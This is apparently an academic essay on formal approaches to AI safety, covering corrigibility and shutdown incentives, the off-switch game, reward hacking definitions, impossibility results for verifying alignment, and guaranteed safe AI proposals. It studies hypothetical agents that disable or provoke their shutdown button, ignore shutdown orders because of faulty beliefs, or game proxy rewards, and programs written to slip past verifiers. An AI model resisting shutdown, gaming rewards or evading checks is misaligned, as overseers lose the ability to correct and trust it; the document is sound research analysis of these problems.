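If some goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, designers might try to remove that reason. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any successors it builds are also corrigible.

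This was too broad to formalise, so they studied a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function U that meets five conditions:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause the press.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
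5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to reward the agent for its normal work if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does, but the second reward is hard to set. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the agent expects a press with probability 0.5. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent expects 7, so it would disable the button even if doing so reduced its reward from normal work to 9. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent expects 15 and would do better to provoke its programmers into pressing the button.

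Soares and colleagues therefore analysed a method based on Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference. The method adds a correction to the shutdown reward so that, for each first action, the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. They proved that such an agent shuts down when told to and won't accept any loss in its normal work to change the chance that somebody presses the button.

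The proof also showed what was wrong with the method. Until it sees whether the button has been pressed, the agent acts as if nobody will ever press it. Suppose the agent values heads at 10 and tails at 0 in a coin toss. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10, and the correction would give the agent the same 10 when the arm pressed the button. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5, and this breaks condition 3. The agent also has no reason to accept any inconvenience to make sure that machines it builds obey the button, which breaks condition 4.

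In this case formal work clarified the concern. The coin example shows in plain words why "the agent should not care about the button" is not a good requirement, even though it sounds like one. Soares and colleagues also found a tension between conditions 4 and 5, since protecting the shutdown mechanism takes effort that the agent could spend on its normal goal, and nobody had specified how much effort it should spend on protection. They called the button a toy model and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

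### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) keeps the assumption that the agent maximises utility, but its robot tries to maximise a human's utility and is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Shutdown has a utility of 0.

Suppose the robot believes its action has a 0.6 probability of being worth 3 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −3. A perfect human allows the action when it is good and presses the off switch when it is bad. A less reliable human makes the wrong choice with probability e.

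| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 3 | −3 | 0.6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect human | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 3(1 − e) | −3e | 1.8 − 3e |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Waiting helps because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

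If the human errs with probability e, waiting is worth 1.8 − 3e and acting is worth 0.6, so the robot waits only if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that its action is bad. If the robot becomes 95% sure that its action is good, acting is worth 2.7 and waiting is worth 2.85 − 3e, so it waits only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot defers only to someone who errs less often than it would by trusting its own judgement.

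Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also model human error more realistically, with people making fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and again find that the robot's incentive to wait depends on both its uncertainty and the human's reliability. Designers can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose.

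The game has two other limits that matter for safety. First, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the human's decision about the switch. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it wanted to know, and then decide for itself. Second, the game assumes that the human knows the value of the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each player see only part of the situation and proves that a robot that sees everything the human sees has no incentive to defer. It also warns that simple remedies, such as giving the human more information, may backfire.

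### When the robot's beliefs contain a mistake

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong with the robot, including its beliefs about what they want. The theorem assumes those beliefs are correct.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. A robot working as intended listens to the human, because the human's instructions give it information about θ. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so even though the robot is uncertain about θ, it takes the risky option and ignores an instruction to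 shut down.

In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which gives an average loss of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. Since the most anyone can gain is 2, people would do better not to run the robot. If the programmers hard-code it to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys. That is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 otherwise, or 0.9 on average. Hard-coding also fails if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the state in which the command works.

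Carey recommends looking for guarantees that need weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module rather than of the robot's entire model of human values. This seems right, since the robot in the off-switch game defers because it reasons correctly about its uncertainty, but people most need it to defer when its reasoning is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues clarified one incentive a machine might have to accept correction. They also treated the switch as a source of advice instead of a last resort, and they listed the effects of a mistaken model as a question for future work.

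### What researchers mean by corrigible

Elliott Thornley instead asked which assumptions make the shutdown problem hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out one of his theorems. Its six assumptions include that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it prefers higher chances of better outcomes, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices. If such an agent can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button, it will reliably prevent the press when it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause the press when it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

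This generalises what happened with the rewards of 4 and 20. It doesn't predict that real systems will satisfy the assumptions, but the assumptions are useful as a list of things to change. One option is to give the agent incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for this and for the kind of uncertainty in the off-switch game. Thornley and colleagues have since worked on agents that make some choices at random.

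Carey later returned to the problem with Tom Everitt in *Human Control* (2023), which distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and any agents it has created really do shut down. These papers all formalise shutdown, but they require different things:

| Source | What the system must do | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, button conditions | Shut down on command, leave the button alone, pass this on to other agents it builds, otherwise pursue its goal | Corrections other than shutdown |
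| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Find waiting for the human at least as good as acting | Mistakes in the robot's model of the human |
| *Human Control* | Produce expected utility for the human of at least 0 | Obedience for its own sake |
| *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* | Neither block nor force shutdown, and work effectively otherwise | Other agents it builds |

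None of these definitions covers everything in the 2015 description, which also ruled out deception and asked the system to repair its own safeguards. A proof of corrigibility is therefore hard to interpret without its definition. For example, the title of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) could refer to any of them. The range of definitions suggests that no single technique fixed the property, whereas one did for the norm ball. But most of the definitions assume an agent that maximises expected utility, which makes it natural to define corrigibility by what the agent has an incentive to do.

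### Reward hacking

The concern about reward hacking is that a system will score well on the reward its designers wrote down while doing badly at what they wanted. In an example Thorstad recounts, an agent lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares the true reward with a proxy, the reward that designers actually use:

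> A proxy is unhackable if a change of policy that increases the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward.

Almost no useful proxy meets this condition if policies may involve chance. Suppose a cleaning robot chooses one of three activities each day:

| | Clean the kitchen | Clean the bathroom | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 10 | 1 | 0 |

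The proxy undervalues cleaning the bathroom but ranks the activities correctly. A robot that always cleans the bathroom gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 9. If it instead cleans the kitchen with probability 0.2 and otherwise does nothing, its expected reward is 2 on both measures. This change raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable.

Changing the numbers slightly wouldn't help. Each policy is a point in a triangle, with the three activities at the corners and mixtures of them in between. Expected reward is linear, meaning that a mixture's reward is the weighted average of the rewards at the corners. Each reward function that isn't constant therefore increases steadily in one direction across the triangle. Unless one of the functions is constant or the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, some small step raises the proxy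 and lowers the true reward. The same reasoning works in any Markov decision process, because expected reward is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

Unlike the theorems about POWER, this result doesn't assume that the agent behaves optimally. A robot that perfectly maximised the proxy would clean the kitchen every day and earn the highest possible true reward. The proxy fails because of a comparison between two worse policies. Such comparisons can matter because training often passes through bad policies before it reaches good ones. But the definition is much stricter than the concern behind it, since it counts every possible change of policy, including those that no training method would make.

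Skalse and colleagues responded by narrowing the set of policies. If the robot must do the same thing every day, only three policies remain, and the proxy above is unhackable because it ranks them correctly. They proved that useful unhackable proxies always exist for policies that involve no randomness and for any finite set of policies. This result is less helpful for language models, whose output is usually partly random.

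*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the original definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes two requirements for a better one. First, it should distinguish a reasonable proxy from a reward function unrelated to the true one, since it would be odd to say that a system had hacked a reward that was never a sensible measure. Second, it should set a threshold for the true reward, and count as hacking only cases where optimising the proxy takes the true reward below that threshold. If the threshold were 9, the true reward of a robot that always cleans the bathroom, a robot that learned to clean the kitchen every day would not be hacking its reward. This is closer to how people use the term "reward hacking".

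Skalse and colleagues clarified the concern even though their definition was too strict to use. Their theorem shows that a reward function that leaves out only a few details is usually unsafe when any change of policy is possible. This result is negative, so a wish for easy guarantees doesn't explain their choice of definition. The later proposal removes false alarms, which is different from covering failures that an earlier definition missed. It still measures success by the true reward, and designers use a proxy because they can't write the true reward down.

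## How impossibility proofs shape definitions of safety

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost all useful proxies are hackable. Other researchers have tried to prove the broader claim that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe. Mathematicians have only a few standard ways to prove that such tasks are impossible, and each works only for certain kinds of property. Someone who wants an impossibility theorem about AI has to define safety in a form that one of these proofs can handle, so the available proof techniques can affect how safety is defined in negative results too.

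### What each impossibility proof requires

Diagonalization, which supplied the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem, also works on programs. In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program eventually halts. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (2019) gives a short proof. Suppose an algorithm H could always decide this. Then someone could write a program that takes the code of any program A, uses H to check whether A halts when run on its own code, and does the opposite, looping forever if H answers yes and halting if H answers no. When this new program runs on its own code, H's answer about it is wrong either way. The argument requires a property that a program can gain or lose by changing what it does, and a checker that must be right about every program, including programs that contain the checker.

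In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any property of the function a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide such a property for every program. One example is the property of never outputting a forbidden word. Suppose a program runs another program, M, hides M's output and then prints the forbidden word. It prints the word only if M halts, so an algorithm that could check every program for the forbidden word could also decide whether any M halts, which no algorithm can do. Rice's result applies only to properties of what a program does. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that an algorithm can decide properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states.

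Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem is about Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Chaitin proved that for any sound theory whose proofs a computer can list, there is a number n such that the theory can't prove K(x) > n for any string x. Suppose a 10,000-bit program searches the theory's proofs for one showing that some string has complexity above a given number, then outputs that string. Setting the number to one million adds fewer than 100 bits. If the search succeeded, a program of about 10,100 bits would output a string whose shortest program is over a million bits long. That is a contradiction, so the theory contains no such proof.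 The argument depends on the property being of a very unusual kind, that something has no short description.

### Safety as never being wrong

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, used diagonalization to argue that an AI system can't be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once. Slightly simplified, their original definitions are:

A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of giving the right answer to a problem whenever a person can prove that answer.

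In their main example, a system A examines programs and reports whether each one always halts. The simplest version of the proof assumes that A uses no randomness and always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, here called G, that runs A on G's own code:

> If A answers that G halts, loop forever. Otherwise, halt.

The conflict then takes four steps:

1. If A answered that G halts, G would loop and A would have made a false claim. A safe system therefore never gives this answer.
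2. Since A never gives this answer, G halts.
3. People who trust A assume that it is safe, so they can follow steps 1 and 2 and prove that G halts.
4. People can therefore prove an answer that A can never give, which means that A is not an AGI.

A longer version of G covers systems that use randomness or might never finish. It inspects a written record of A's run instead of running A.

### Which definitions the proof depends on

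Step 3 relies on the definition of trust. Steps 1 and 2 prove only that G halts if A is safe, and a capable system could prove that too. People then assume that A is safe and conclude that G halts, which Panigrahy and Sharan count as a proof. If A isn't safe, the people who trusted it may be wrong about G.

A can't announce the same conclusion, but this has little to do with how well it reasons. Imagine a program that gives an engineer named Smith an hour to certify that it will halt, then loops forever if she does and halts if she doesn't. If Smith never makes mistakes, she can't certify the program. She may know that it will halt, but certifying it would make it loop forever. Her colleagues can certify it, and so can A. If A's limitation meant that it fell short of human-level reasoning, Smith would fall short too.

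This oddity counts as a failure because the definition of AGI requires the system to match people on every problem, including problems built around its own code. A system that outperformed every living mathematician would still not meet the definition because of G.

The definition of safety suits the proof better than it captures the concern about safety. By this definition, a system that gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent is safe, while a single wrong train time makes a system unsafe. In the version published in 2026, Panigrahy and Sharan keep the argument but replace "safety" with "accuracy" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". They describe accuracy as related to reliability and, "in some situations, even safety". The new terms are better and make the theorem sound much less alarming.

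Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result holds for strict definitions and that looser ones might allow all three properties, but they show that some ways of loosening the definitions don't help. Suppose A may give probabilities and counts as safe if they are within 0.25 of the truth. A new program can then run A on itself many times, estimate whether A answers "halts" more than half the time, and do the opposite. A has to abstain completely, and the program then halts with a probability of at least 0.99. The problem also doesn't depend on programs that run forever. If the question is whether a program halts within T steps, a safe A must answer "don't know" about some program unless A itself runs for nearly T steps, while people who trust A have a short proof. Retraining A to handle G doesn't help either, because somebody can write a new G for the retrained system.

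Their comparison with chess is less convincing. They argue that a system that struggled with positions most players can solve would not have human-level reasoning. But a chess position doesn't contain a copy of the player and change in response to her answer. They concede that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and speculate that self-referring cases may arise as systems become more general. That may happen, for instance if someone attacks a verifier, but the verifier can then return "don't know" and its operator can refuse to run the program, which would usually do little harm.

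### Complexity and compliance

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies Chaitin's argument to policies for AI systems. Hasan writes a single decision by a system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output should follow. P(x) means that the output complies. For any sound theory T that can express these ideas and whose proofs a computer can list, Hasan proves that once n is large enough, T can't prove any statement of the form

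> P(x) and K(x) > n

As in Chaitin's argument, the proof uses a program that searches for a proof of such a statement and outputs x. The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on the policy. Anyone who proved the whole statement would also have proved K(x) > n, which Chaitin had already shown to be unprovable. The theorem would still hold if one replaced P(x) with "2 + 2 = 4".

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This doesn't follow, because certifying a case means proving P(x), and nobody needs to prove K(x) > n as well. One of Hasan's examples of a policy is a minimum stopping distance. Suppose x records that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and is 50 metres from an obstacle when it starts to brake. It will stop after

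> 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres

so the decision complies with a policy of stopping before the obstacle. If x also includes a camera image with millions of unpredictable pixel values, its complexity may be far higher than the theory can prove. The proof of compliance is the same line of arithmetic either way.

This reasoning works for every policy that an algorithm can decide. When P(x) is true, the algorithm reaches "yes" after finitely many steps, and any theory with basic arithmetic can confirm each step. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a matching result about a gatekeeper that approves or rejects programs written by an AI assistant. If an algorithm can decide which programs comply, a finite rulebook backed by checkable evidence can cover all the compliant programs and no others.

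Hasan shows that complex compliant cases exist, assuming that at least a fixed share of strings comply. For example, if one in every 1,024 strings of 1,000 bits complies, some compliant string has a complexity of at least 990, because there are too few programs shorter than 990 bits to produce them all. But a complex string's compliance may still be easy to prove.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of P(x) to each case for a verifier to check, but this remedy is in tension with the conclusion. Hasan's definition of a verifier already describes a checker for such proofs. If every compliant case has a proof in T, the fixed verifier can certify them all. If some compliant cases have no proof in T, there is no proof to attach to them.

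A conclusion like Hasan's does hold when compliance depends on everything a program will ever do. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't certify this program, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking procedure, so the result is related to Chaitin's theorem. The difficulty arises because there is no time limit, whereas Hasan's cases are single decisions with a recorded output.

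The selection hypothesis explains Hasan's statement very well. The statement includes the clause K(x) > n because Chaitin's proof requires it. Someone worried about a car's brakes does not need a proof that the car's sensor data have no short description.

### Building systems that people can check

Rice's theorem is closer to the original concern, since it covers what a system does. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a "judge" already exists, a function that takes a system's input and output and returns true or false. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. Some programs meet this condition and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned.

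The undecidability argument concerns arbitrary programs. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that such limits apply to guarantees across all inputs and do not make every individual case unsolvable. Turing, for example, proved that his own factorial program halts, despite his theorem about halting. Engineers can likewise choose a design whose safety they know how to prove, without needing a method that works on every program. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from components and operations with proven properties, and cite a similar proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. This is a good answer to the undecidability argument, but it leaves open whether such designs can match the abilities of systems that nobody knows how to verify.

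Melo and colleagues want every system to halt within a fixed number of steps. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input length is also fixed, one could in principle check every possible input, but even for 28-by-28 images in pure black and white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) of them. To reduce the computation, Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge on each output and replacing any that it rejects with a safe default. An agent made by running a language model in a loop may never halt, but a counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee.

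They also write that a guarantee of halting makes other properties decidable, but this is true only if the inputs are limited too. Consider a program that takes a number n, checks whether every even number from 4 to n is the sum of two primes, and gives a forbidden output if it finds an exception. It halts on every input, but it avoids the forbidden output for every n only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle described the conjecture as an open problem in November 2026.

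Gumbau Mezquita objects that limiting systems to finite, halting machines helps only with one machine at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AGI needs a guarantee of this breadth because it may rewrite itself into another machine. Designers could forbid rewriting, or allow only changes they can verify, but Gumbau Mezquita would not call the resulting system general. The paper defines general systems as those that can compute anything computable and modify themselves without restriction. By this definition, a system that could do every human job but had stopped changing would be "narrow". The claimed conflict between safety and generality therefore depends largely on how generality is defined.

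Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system can halt reliably and still be misaligned, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. This is the specification problem, which Albarghouthi considers harder than verification. Rice's theorem applies only to precisely defined properties, so a proof based on it has to assume that this problem is already solved.

### What finite evidence can settle

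Pérez-Acle's account of the limits is more useful because it treats catching violations and approving safe programs as separate tasks. The table shows whether finite evidence is enough to confirm every violation, and whether it is enough to confirm every case of compliance. It assumes that programs can run forever unless the requirement sets a limit.

| Requirement | Every violation | Every case of compliance |
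|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged over a fixed number of steps and requests | Yes | Yes |

A record of a program performing the forbidden action proves a violation, but a record of good behaviour never proves that the program will stay safe, because it may perform the action on the next step. For confidentiality, two reports that match so far may differ later, and a shorter report may only mean that the program is slower to finish it. Pérez-Acle proves in general that evidence can confirm a property of visible behaviour only if some finite record settles it regardless of what the program does afterwards. This gives some support to the clarification hypothesis, since people who never use a verifier can still benefit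 from knowing that a test might catch every violation without being able to clear every safe program.

A time limit makes all these requirements decidable, but checking them can be slow. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that is always right must sometimes run for nearly the whole time limit.

Such programs seem to be rare unless written on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each one for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest, but running them for 128 steps missed none. This is reassuring about accidents but weak evidence about programs from a capable AI system, which might write one specifically to get past the check. Pérez-Acle also notes that a different mix of programs would give different rates.

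Pérez-Acle also advises people who need a checkable guarantee to rephrase their requirements. Instead of "never opens the safe", they could require that a program "publishes a signed attestation before acting", because a finite record can establish that. This advice tells designers to choose safety properties according to which proof techniques are available. The new requirement may be useful, but a program could meet it and still open the safe.

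Pérez-Acle accepts other solutions too, and several systems already in use keep a version of the original prohibition by giving up one of the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption given up | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The checker must approve every safe program | eBPF, which admits extensions to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe | It rejects some safe programs |
| Programs may run without limit | Ethereum, which limits the computation in each transaction | Checking may take about as long as running the program |
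| The checker must decide before the program runs | A monitor that blocks the forbidden action when the program attempts it | The program may fail partway through its task |
| The checker must find the evidence itself | Proof-carrying code, where each program arrives with a proof | Authors have to supply proofs, and some safe programs have none that the checker accepts |

The theorems rule out a universal verifier, so anyone who claims to have one must be relying on a restriction like these. The theorems still allow strong guarantees for a particular system, but every method in the table requires someone to name the forbidden action in advance, and Pérez-Acle acknowledges that a specified event is not a model of harm.

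## Proposals that start from the harm to be ruled out

Some researchers want to decide first which outcomes are unacceptable, then describe the part of the world where those outcomes could happen, and only then look for a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of approaches its name. If this works, people could choose a property for its importance and develop the proof technique afterward.

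### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. The world model describes how the AI's outputs lead to those effects. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Local robustness and the other norm-ball properties relate a network's inputs to its outputs. With a world model, a specification can refer to outcomes instead, such as somebody getting hurt. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where it can't be exact. They also want the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI can remain a black box, because a verifier can check each output before anyone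 acts on it.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide. These are some of the levels:

| | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
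| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc testing | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The top level for world models is awkward for a proposal about harm, because whether somebody gets hurt depends on what the world is like, while a statement about what a program computes can hold in every possible world.

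### What a self-driving car would need

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, including a self-driving car. The car's specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, with a smaller set for a backup system. The world model covers the car's other components, other road users, the road layout and the weather.

Take a single rule, that the car must not hit a pedestrian. The rule concerns the positions of a car and a person, so nobody has to define "is a picture of a pedestrian" in order to write it down. This is a real advantage over properties of the classifier alone. But before anyone can prove that the car obeys the rule, engineers have to commit to assumptions like these (the numbers are invented):

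> The car travels at no more than 20 metres per second. It detects every person ahead from at least 60 metres away. It starts to brake within half a second of detecting someone. Its brakes slow it by at least 5 metres per second squared.

The car then covers at most 10 metres before it brakes. Its speed and braking are the same as in the earlier stopping-distance example, so it takes another 40 metres to stop, for a total of at most 50. The proof is trivial, and its conclusion depends entirely on the assumptions. On ice, the brakes might slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, and it would need 110 metres to stop. A pedestrian might also step out from behind a van 15 metres away. If the model allows for this everywhere, no car travelling at 20 metres per second can satisfy the rule. The engineers must then lower the speed near parked vehicles or assume that people don't step out.

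The assumption about detection is the hardest to justify because it concerns a neural network and a camera. Proving it would require a mathematical account of which images a camera can produce when a person is in front of it. The definition missing from the stop sign example is still missing, but it is now needed in the world model instead of the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect some assumptions to fail, so they want a monitor that watches for this and a backup controller that can bring the car to a safe state. They also show how to allow for error in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a rule proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

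> (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million per second, the guarantee is 99.6% for an hour of driving but less than 3% for a thousand hours. The value of ε has to come from experience because the proof can't establish it.

The specification for AI that translates programs from one language to another is close to a mathematical property. It requires that both programs do the same thing and that the new one has no security flaws of certain listed kinds. Some of the other applications are much further from a proof, because their specifications are still concerns in ordinary words. A medical system must "precisely diagnose diseases", and an AI that manages the climate must keep it stable. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. They also warn that a measurable proxy for "harm" may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises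 for it.

### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already made the stronger claim that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence. They want AI to write proof-carrying code that meets a human specification, and secure hardware that runs nothing else. People would have to understand only the specification and the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the design software, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that spread the virus would each need a proof of safety to run, so the plot could fail at any stage.

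Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that only proof is enough rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which axioms prove every statement that is true in all the mathematical structures satisfying them. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. This inference is fair for a computer with finitely many states and a complete description, because checking every state would amount to a proof. It fails for the machine that makes DNA, because the axioms would have to describe human bodies, and a missing proof might mean only that the description has gaps.

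Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that it complies, and they consider the coding and the proof the hard steps. Albarghouthi, by contrast, thinks specification is harder than verification. Tegmark and Omohundro partly avoid this disagreement by suggesting where to start. They argue that provable safety isn't premature, even though nobody can formalise "Don't harm humans", because it can achieve "huge wins" with things that are easy to specify. Their main example is that nobody should gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This is a reasonable place to start, since break-ins do a lot of damage, but it means that even a plan this ambitious for ruling out catastrophe begins with properties people can already specify.

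### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees about physical outcomes are out of reach. Physics, chemistry and biology don't provide complete sets of rules that a prover could use. Even if they did, the prover would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, such as the state of a human body. Any proof would therefore concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, as quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to his post and others. He pointed to the Perseverance rover, whose engineers obtained a guarantee that bugs in the onboard code would not make the software fail during the landing on Mars. They had no proof about the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

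Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme described below, objected to Dickson's claim that advocates expect failure rates of 0%, arguing that a specification can instead limit the probability of harm. The 2024 proposal does allow this, but such a limit is less reassuring when somebody is trying to cause the failure. If each attempt to get a dangerous order past a DNA machine has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

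Dickson was also accused of attacking a proposal nobody had made. He had argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take years of simulated time in a model of an entire human body. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the much narrower goal of building a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a list of forbidden sequences might be enough for that.

The charge is only partly right. Tegmark and Omohundro want design software to produce only what is "provably safe for humans", and one of the eight applications in the 2024 paper requires the system to reject any sequence that could be used to make a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The broad version had therefore been proposed. The narrow version is easier to defend because it replaces the harm with a list, but a new virus that isn't on the list would satisfy it.

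*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* has a better answer to the main objection. A model doesn't have to be exact if it never rules out something that can happen. It can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value, just as the car's engineers assumed only a minimum braking force. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, and it doesn't need complete data about starting conditions. The post also describes how to use short-term guarantees. Engineers prove only that, over the next couple of steps, an advanced controller will keep the system in a state from which a cautious backup could still rescue it, and they repeat the check as the system runs.

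This works well when loose bounds are enough. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. An easy way is to assume that people might do anything, but then almost nothing can be proved, as with the pedestrian and the van. A useful proof that a chatbot won't manipulate its users would have to rule out some human reactions, and nobody knows which ones can safely be ruled out. The post's example of a good abstraction comes from a table-tennis robot, whose designers modelled the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but the post concedes that the model has no certified limit on its error.

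### Hatfield-Dodds on properties and specifications

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million software developers use. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes four things that are easy to confuse. A property is something that should always or never be true. A specification, in his usage, describes what the system does, and may ensure many properties. The implementation is the program that carries out the specification, and reality is what people care about. Something can go wrong in each step from one to the next.

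The testing tool Hypothesis tests whether a program has a given property without needing a full specification or a description of how the program works. For example, a developer might state that sorting a list never changes its length, and the tool searches for a list that breaks this rule. Developers who test this way can choose a property because it matters, even if no technique could prove it. But a search that finds no counterexample doesn't show that none exists.

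Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but objects to exaggerated claims for it. He says that models with billions of weights are far too large to verify, and that proofs about idealised real numbers don't apply to the rounded numbers computers use. This doesn't rule out a verifier that checks an AI's outputs rather than its weights. He also says that adding a world model only moves the problem, because researchers must then show that the model matches reality. In his view, proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He would rather researchers asked directly what could go wrong and why. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems, which will remain better than verified software at many tasks.

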